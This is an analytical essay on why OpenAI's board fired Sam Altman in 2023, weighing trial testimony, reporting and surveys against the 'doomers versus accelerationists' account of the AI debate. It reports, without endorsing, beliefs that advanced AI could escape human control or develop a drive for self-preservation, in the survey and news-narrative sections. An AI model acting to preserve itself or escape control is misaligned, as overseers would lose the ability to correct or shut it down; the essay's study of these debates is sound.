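In April 2026 Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz published an investigation in The New Yorker that drew on Sutskever's memos and more than 200 pages of Amodei's private notes. Tech Brew reported that Amodei had written, "the problem with OpenAI is Sam himself". Amodei left OpenAI years before the vote and now runs Anthropic, a competitor. His notes support the claim that colleagues had long distrusted Altman, but they can't show what four directors thought in November 2023.

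According to Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026), some directors concluded from the documents that Altman "could not be trusted" in a job that put humanity's future in his hands. Few people would describe running an ordinary software company that way, so the directors' beliefs about AGI seem to have made them value honesty more.

The New Yorker also reported that in mid-2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of its computing power to a team working on the dangers of very advanced AI, but gave it only 1 or 2 percent. The shortfall would help explain the firing only if the directors knew about it and acted on it. Altman told the magazine that his "vibes don't match a lot of the traditional AI-safety stuff", but that OpenAI would still run safety projects. He disputes a separate allegation that he was once fired from Y Combinator.

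### Testimony at the trial

Musk's case went to trial in Oakland, California, in spring 2026. Musk owned a rival AI company and his lawyers wanted jurors to distrust Altman, so their questions focused on lying, but witnesses answered under oath.

Toner said in video testimony that the process began when Sutskever confided his concerns to her (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*). She said there was "no one single cause" but a pattern "related to his honesty and candor, his resistance of board oversight". According to Robertson and Lopatto's live notes for The Verge, she also testified that she had learned of ChatGPT from screenshots on Twitter and wasn't surprised, because she was used to the board knowing little. The Ringer (2026) quoted her description of Altman's "habit of putting words in other people's mouths".

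McCauley said in recorded testimony that she voted to remove Altman over lies and deception that fostered a "toxic culture of lying" (Atkins, 2026, *OpenAI CEO Altman Fueled 'Toxic Culture Of Lying,' Jury Told*). She doubted that OpenAI's unusual structure could work with a chief executive who told the board so little, according to *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*. The same article describes the release of GPT-4 in India as another warning sign for the board. In Hagey's account, Microsoft had tested the model there before the joint safety board approved it, and Altman had not told the directors. The incident therefore concerned both a safety procedure and Altman's candour with the board.

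Murati's recorded testimony is the hardest to fit into two camps. She said Altman told "one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). A reporter's post in Futurism's *Under Oath* records that, when asked whether he had been candid with her, she paused for a long time and answered "not always". Although she supplied much of the case against Altman, she had wanted him to remain chief executive, and had pressed the directors for a fuller justification, because she feared that OpenAI would fall apart.

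Shivon Zilis, who left the board before the vote, recalled directors' "extreme concern" that the company was releasing ChatGPT "without any semblance of board communication". Her testimony calls for caution because she works for Musk's company Neuralink and has four children with him, but it agrees with Toner's on this point. Sutskever testified in person that Altman's conduct was "not conducive to any grand goal", including safe AGI, according to the Reuters story carried by the radio station 97.9 WEVE.

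Altman testified that he "was not trying to deceive the board" and spoke of "misunderstandings", according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*. Musk's lawyer named Sutskever, Murati, Toner and McCauley as witnesses who had said that Altman lied to, misled or deceived them. The Mendocino Voice reported that Altman said he was not aware of their testimony but disagreed with it. He also testified that the board gave him almost no reason for firing him beyond saying he had been less than forthcoming, according to Quartz (2026). KTVU's *Live updates* reported that the judge accepted an advisory jury's verdict and dismissed Musk's claims. The case was about whether OpenAI had betrayed its founding purpose, so the result doesn't settle why the board fired Altman.

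The four witnesses' agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Murati gave screenshots to Sutskever, he put them in his memo, and Toner and McCauley read it, so a mistake by Murati could have misled all three. But the two directors also had their own experiences, such as the ChatGPT release and Altman's alleged false claim that McCauley wanted Toner to leave the board.

### Which cause each piece of evidence supports

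| Evidence | Under oath | Altman moved too fast | Altman was not honest | Altman was not honest about safety procedures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shear, November 2023 | No | Against | Not addressed | Not addressed |
| WilmerHale's findings, March 2024 | No | Against | For | Not addressed |
| Toner's podcast interview, May 2024 | No | Weak | For | For |
| Hao's and Hagey's books, May 2025 | No | Weak; Sutskever feared AGI | For | For |
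| Sutskever's deposition, October 2025 | Yes | Weak | For | For, at second hand |
| The New Yorker, April 2026 | No | Some; OpenAI neglected safety work | For | For |
| Trial testimony, May 2026 | Yes | Weak | For | For; GPT-4 in India |

### The case for the two-camp account

Even if everything the directors said about Altman's honesty is true, it is not obvious why they thought it justified dismissal. WilmerHale did not think his conduct required it, and Murati, who had complained about him herself, wanted him to stay. The directors may have thought that a dishonest head of OpenAI might endanger everyone. Three of the four who voted to dismiss him had reasons to think so, since Toner and McCauley had ties to effective altruism and Sutskever feared AGI.

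Events after the firing give this argument some support. Sutskever testified about a meeting at which executives warned the board that OpenAI would be destroyed without Altman, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. He recalled Toner replying, in even more direct terms, that its destruction would be consistent with the mission. He also recalled a proposal that weekend to merge OpenAI with Anthropic, whose leaders would have taken charge. Toner seemed to him the most supportive of the directors. When OpenAI's lawyer questioned him, he confirmed that Toner had once been associated with Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation linked to Holden Karnofsky, who is married to Anthropic's co-founder Daniela Amodei.

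Toner was answering an ultimatum, after the vote, when she indicated that she would rather lose OpenAI than reinstate Altman. That position didn't put the company first, but neither did OpenAI's Charter. The merger talks also came after the vote, when the board urgently needed someone to run OpenAI. Sutskever didn't know which side had approached the other, and he said the talks ended very quickly because of practical obstacles.

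### The case against it

Two of Altman's most senior managers made the first complaints, which were about how he treated people and what he told them. The directors then gave his job to Murati, the chief technology officer, who had helped build OpenAI's products. A board of doomers would presumably have wanted to slow those products down. Shear, who replaced Murati, said the board supported continuing to sell them.

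Sutskever fits especially poorly in a doomer camp. He thought Toner's paper praising Anthropic was "not far from obviously inappropriate" and at one point supported removing her from the board, though weeks later he voted with her. He considered Amodei's demands to run research unfair and was "very unhappy" about the proposed merger with Anthropic. When the lawyer asked whether destroying OpenAI would have served its mission that weekend, he said he could imagine extreme circumstances in which it might, but that at the time his answer was "definitely 'No'".

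D'Angelo also doesn't fit the account of doomers against accelerationists well. Only some reporters linked him to effective altruism. He was probably the director who asked Sutskever for the screenshots, and without his vote the motion would have failed. He then stayed on the board that took Altman back.

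## Whether two camps describe the AI debate

Even if the two-camp account was wrong about OpenAI's board, it could still be right about the wider debate over AI. Many reporters assumed it was right about that debate, and critics began to object in the week of the firing. Some said the account left out a large group of people, and others said the two camps were really one. Emmett Shear's posts suggested that a person could belong to both. These objections have different premises, so a good reply to one may not answer the others.

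### People concerned with present harms

Gina Helfrich published her objection in The Scotsman on 22 November 2023, in an article that the University of Edinburgh also published as *OpenAI corporate chaos reveals the war between AI 'doomers' and 'boomers'*. Helfrich thought both camps existed but held a third view. She didn't believe AGI was close, and she called existential risk largely "a bugbear and a distraction". She wanted regulators to concentrate on harms AI was already causing, such as psychological damage to the gig workers who clean up AI models, persistent bias, and a heavy water and carbon footprint. People who shared her view had organised an "AI Fringe" around the British government's AI Safety Summit that month because the summit focused on existential risk.

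The two-camp account leaves out people who want regulation, as many doomers do, but who, like accelerationists, don't expect extinction. Reporters could have found a more detailed account. Two months before the firing, Schneier on Security's *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power* (2023) had divided the debate into three, and *The Stories We Govern By* (2025) later found three groups of stories about AI risk.

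Helfrich also claimed that talk of extinction or utopia draws attention away from present harms, which suits the companies that build AI. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) similarly argues that more recent predictions of an AI takeover distract the public and regulators from the economic and computing power that companies are already accumulating. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), a reply to a Nature editorial that made a similar argument, asks why people shouldn't care about both kinds of risk and the connections between them. That is a fair answer to anyone who thinks the two concerns are incompatible, but it doesn't resolve Helfrich's complaint about attention, because it leaves open how much money or political attention each should get.

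A reporter could answer Helfrich more directly. Nobody has shown that any of the four directors who dismissed Altman put present harms first, so an explanation of their vote loses little by leaving out people who do. But this defends only the explanation of the firing, and an article that presents doomers and accelerationists as the whole AI debate is still wrong. AI has advanced considerably since 2023, which makes Helfrich's doubts about AGI harder to share, but a biased hiring system harms applicants whether or not AGI is near.

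### Rivals who expect the same future

In Truthdig, Torres asks readers to imagine a map of ideologies five feet square, with accelerationism and effective altruism about an inch apart and AI ethics about three feet from both. Torres places the first two so close together because members of e/acc and longtermists want much the same future. Both want civilisation to grow as large as possible and spread through space, both think AGI will probably be necessary for this, and neither group insists that the inhabitants be biological humans. Members of e/acc want to maximise the energy civilisation uses, while longtermists want to maximise the total value of the lives in it, but a civilisation that filled the galaxy might do both. Torres calls their quarrel a "family dispute" and quotes Verdon's admission that "EA and e/acc align on quite a few things".

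In Citation Needed's *Effective obfuscation*, the technology writer Molly White focuses on an assumption both camps share, that a very powerful AGI is "just around the corner". She argues that this assumption leaves little room to discuss hidden labour, algorithmic bias or the rights of artists. Cory Doctorow drew on her article in Pluralistic's *The real AI fight* and wrote that the two camps were "effectively standing on the same spot". He supports some uses of AI, and praises a human rights group for using a language model to find police officers' names in wrongful conviction files.

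Doctorow overstates the agreement, though. He writes that accelerationists also believe language models could become capable of annihilating or enslaving humanity, but Torres quotes Verdon putting the probability of an existential catastrophe from AGI at "zero or near zero".

People who agree on what is coming can still disagree about whether to slow it down. Yudkowsky has warned about superintelligence for many years and wants a ban on AI research. Altman took the same forecast seriously but helped start OpenAI, and *Method, Mind, and Morality* (Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans, 2026) notes that he has called Yudkowsky critical in that decision.

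Torres concedes that the differences are "not trivial". Longtermists want governments to regulate AGI projects. Most accelerationists are libertarians, and they argue that the best protection against one dangerous AGI is a thousand good ones, built by anyone who wants to.

The distance between the camps therefore depends on which of their views are compared. They have similar views about the year 3000, but they would be on opposite sides of a bill to regulate AI laboratories next month. People who work on AI ethics might well support that bill alongside the longtermists. The objection also applies to only some of the people journalists called "accelerationists". An investor who wants fewer rules and quicker returns needn't have any opinion about colonising space.

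### People who don't fit

In August 2023, three months before he became OpenAI's interim chief executive, Shear described himself on X as "a doomer" who was "basically e/acc on literally everything except" the attempt to build human-level AI. Vice's *'I'm a Doomer'* reported that he was replying to someone who had called doomerism "primitive". Shear also called himself a techno-optimist. He thought progress was the right direction, but compared AGI to a spiked pit on the way, which a person could want to avoid without wanting to turn back.

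On 18 November, the day after the firing, Shear posted a chart with his own definitions, in which a doomer wants to slow research on AI's capabilities and a "safetyist" wants regulation to require safety and prevent bias. By these definitions, a safetyist may never have worried about extinction, and someone who fears it isn't a doomer unless they also want a slowdown. Shear's view of Meta doesn't fit a division into two camps either. CJR put the company's LeCun at the head of the accelerationists, but in June Shear had praised Meta as "in many ways, the only company taking AI safety truly seriously", because it wasn't building the most advanced models.

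Other prominent people are just as hard to place in either camp. Torres thinks Altman "still has one foot in the AI safety camp" because he has asked for regulation. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, published an essay on techno-optimism ten days after the firing. Nielsen (2023) observed in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism* that the essay's position was not solely "slow down" or "go faster".

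A defender of the two-camp account can reply that Shear's one exception is what the camps are arguing about. He said that if AI was developing at a speed of 10, he wanted a speed of 1 or 2, and he had mocked e/acc as a movement "that rejects reality". If the labels only describe whether someone thinks companies should race to build AGI, Shear is straightforwardly a doomer.

The reply works, but it makes the labels much less informative. A reader who learned that Shear was a doomer could not infer that he disliked markets, technology or economic growth. Every classification has awkward cases, and a few would not matter much, but Altman and Shear were both chief executives of OpenAI within the same week, so an account of that week should be able to classify them.

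### Ethics against alignment

*Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2023) makes the most detailed case against dividing people who discuss AI into two groups, but it addresses a different division from doomers and accelerationists. Its two stereotypes are Ethics, for people who work on present social harms, and Alignment, for people who fear that AI will escape human control. The quarrel between these groups became prominent in March 2023, when researchers who work on present harms criticised the open letter that asked for a six-month pause. An earlier version of the paper, *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* (2023), came out within weeks of the firing.

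Bristow and colleagues make a case that only partly applies to doomers and accelerationists. They list a good deal of common ground between Ethics and Alignment. Neither trusts technology companies to behave responsibly, and both support many of the same rules, most of which accelerationists reject. If anything, this common ground supports the two-camp account, because Ethics and Alignment can be placed on one side of an argument about regulation and e/acc on the other.

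The paper's more general arguments do apply here. People disagree about whether AI will soon do most paid work, whether open models are dangerous and how much power AI companies should have, among other things. A person's answer to one of these questions does not reliably predict their answers to the others. Political and demographic groups also include people on both sides of the argument over uncontrollable AI. The paper names e/acc as only one of many other groups, alongside regulators, security professionals, open-source developers and "d/acc", a label associated with Buterin.

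Bristow and colleagues also warn that the labels can make the conflict worse. When people sort themselves into two exclusive groups, each side has fewer "surprising validators", members who publicly admit that an opponent is right about something. Bristow and colleagues cite climate change and Covid-19 as debates that division damaged. The warning is plausible for AI, but nobody has measured whether the words "doomer" and "accelerationist" have this effect.

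### What AI researchers told surveys

A survey suggests that mixed opinions like Shear's and Buterin's are common among AI researchers. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) questioned 2,778 people who had published at one of six leading AI venues in the previous year. They ran the survey in autumn 2023, around the time of the firing, and asked about both very good and very bad outcomes.

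Of these researchers, 68.3 percent thought that good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones. Among these net optimists, 48 percent still gave at least a 5 percent chance to extremely bad outcomes such as human extinction. Multiplying the two figures gives the share of all respondents who held both opinions:

0.683 × 0.48 ≈ 0.33

About a third of the researchers were optimists who thought there was a real chance of catastrophe. Among the pessimists, 59 percent gave extremely good outcomes at least a 5 percent chance.

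*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that respondents gave a median probability of 5 percent, and a mean of 16.2 percent, that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. A mean so far above the median indicates that a minority gave very high numbers. That minority may deserve the name "doomers", but it is at one end of a range, and most respondents gave answers between zero and certainty.

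Researchers in the survey disagreed over whether faster or slower progress would be better for humanity, but they broadly agreed that research on reducing AI's risks should have a higher priority. The survey included only researchers, so it doesn't cover the views of investors, executives or activists.

A smaller survey gives the two-camp account more support. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, emailed 1,090 people and got 111 replies, about two-thirds of them from academics. Participants rated their agreement with nine statements on a five-point scale, and Field found two clusters of belief:

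- People who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to think that catastrophic risks were overstated and that anyone could simply turn off a badly behaved AI. They also wanted AGI sooner.
- People who saw AI as an uncontrollable agent tended to expect advanced systems to develop a drive for self-preservation. They knew more about safety research and wanted more caution.

*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) overstates this result by describing it as "two polarized camps". Field drew a link between two beliefs when their correlation was at least 0.25. At that threshold, one answer accounts for about 6 percent (the square of 0.25) of the variation in the other. Correlations like these can also appear when opinions form a smooth range with most people near the middle. To show that there are two camps, a researcher would need to find that few people hold the views in between.

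Field's percentages suggest that quite a few people hold beliefs from both clusters. In the survey, 43 percent of participants agreed that catastrophic risks were overstated, a belief from the "tool" cluster, and 77 percent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about such risks, a belief from the "agent" cluster. These figures add up to 120 percent, so if everyone answered both questions, at least 20 percent agreed with both.

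The clusters also don't match the labels in the news. The founders of e/acc expect intelligence to move beyond biological life, which fits poorly with seeing AI as a tool. Only 17 percent of Field's participants agreed that safety work often slows progress and wastes time. Industry employees disagreed slightly more than safety researchers did, although the two groups had only about 18 and 10 people.

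### What studies of AI news counted

Journalists had begun to link AI with danger well before the firing. Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024), in *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, collected articles from 18 popular English-language news sites from the six months before and the six months after ChatGPT's release. They used software to label the situation described in each sentence about AI, such as a warning with a speaker and a topic. Coverage rose tenfold after the release, and sentences about AI more often involved dangers and risks.

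Gilardi, Kasirzadeh and colleagues (2024), in *We need to understand the effect of narratives about generative AI*, divide the debate into four narratives. Hertie School's *Anita Gohdes* (2024), a summary from one author's university, describes them:

- Existential risk: future AI could escape human control and even cause extinction.
- Effective accelerationism: AI should develop rapidly, because its benefits far outweigh minimal risks.
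- Immediate societal risks: deepfakes, environmental damage and unequal access matter more than speculation about the distant future.
- Balanced risks: governments should deal with existential and immediate risks together.

The two-camp account includes only the first two of the four narratives. Helfrich's article belongs to the third, and *Big Bang, Low Bar* is close to the fourth. Gilardi and colleagues found that 46 percent of articles on generative AI were negative, but a negative article could belong to any narrative except perhaps the accelerationist one. According to Anthis and colleagues, this work examined the volume and tone of AI news and proposed the four narratives. The narratives are useful for describing the debate, but the 46 percent figure doesn't measure how much space newspapers gave to each.

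*Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) counted the kinds of risk that journalists wrote about. It used a language model, GPT-4o, to summarise and classify the negative effects of AI described in articles from 27 countries. Among the articles that reported harms, 50.6 percent covered societal risks such as lost jobs and political deception, and 32.9 percent covered legal and rights-related risks such as discrimination. Existential risks appeared in 7.24 percent and environmental risks in 1.86 percent. An article could count in more than one category.

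This counts against Helfrich's claim about distraction. Societal risks appeared in about seven times as many articles as existential ones, so talk of extinction had not crowded societal risks out of the news, although the environmental harms she mentioned got very little attention. Still, a few articles about extinction could influence ministers more than hundreds about jobs. The classification is also rough. When the team checked a sample of 1,060 summaries, it found that GPT-4o had put 14.6 percent in a plainly wrong category. GPT-4o did so badly on concentrated power that the team left that subject out of the comparison.

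Anthis and colleagues found a division closer to two camps. They used software to analyze newspapers and tweets, and conducted 57 interviews with AI professionals in 2021 and 2023. They identified three main debates: how people should build AI, whether it is a tool or something more like a colleague, and whether to slow its development or speed it up. On the moral questions, interviewees tended to stress either the benefits or the risks, seldom both.

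The interviewees who wanted caution were not all doomers. Their concerns included racial bias, environmental damage and the power of large companies. One compared AI firms to the British manufacturers who bought cotton cheaply in India and sold cloth back to Indians. People can have these concerns without believing that AI will cause human extinction, so a two-sided debate over the speed of AI development isn't necessarily between doomers and accelerationists.

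JRC (2025), a report from the European Commission's research service, tracked the volume of news on generative AI. It lists January 2023, May 2023 and early 2024 as notable peaks, but not November 2023, the month of the firing.

| Study | News articles | Period | Includes the firing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ryazanov and colleagues | 5,846 | May 2022 to May 2023 | No |
| Allaham and colleagues | 16,312 that reported harms | January 2022 to October 2024 | Yes |
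| JRC | 293,729 | January 2022 to July 2025 | Yes |
| Anthis and colleagues | 371,312 | January 2018 to June 2024 | Yes |

No study appears to have measured coverage of the OpenAI crisis, so it is unclear whether most articles about the firing used the two-camp account or only some prominent ones did. Coders could find out without much difficulty by checking each article from those two weeks for whether it names two camps, whether it gives their conflict as the cause, and whether it mentions anyone outside them, much as Semetko and Valkenburg's coders did with Dutch political news.

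### The word "doomer" in 2026

People have used the word "doomer" more loosely since the firing. In 2023 Doctorow used "doomers" for people who feared that AI would wake up and destroy humanity. Salon's *AI doomerism is misplaced* (June 2026) discussed his new book, but the article's own grounds for pessimism are data centres, mass surveillance and war crimes. These are much closer to the concerns that Helfrich said the two-camp account left out.
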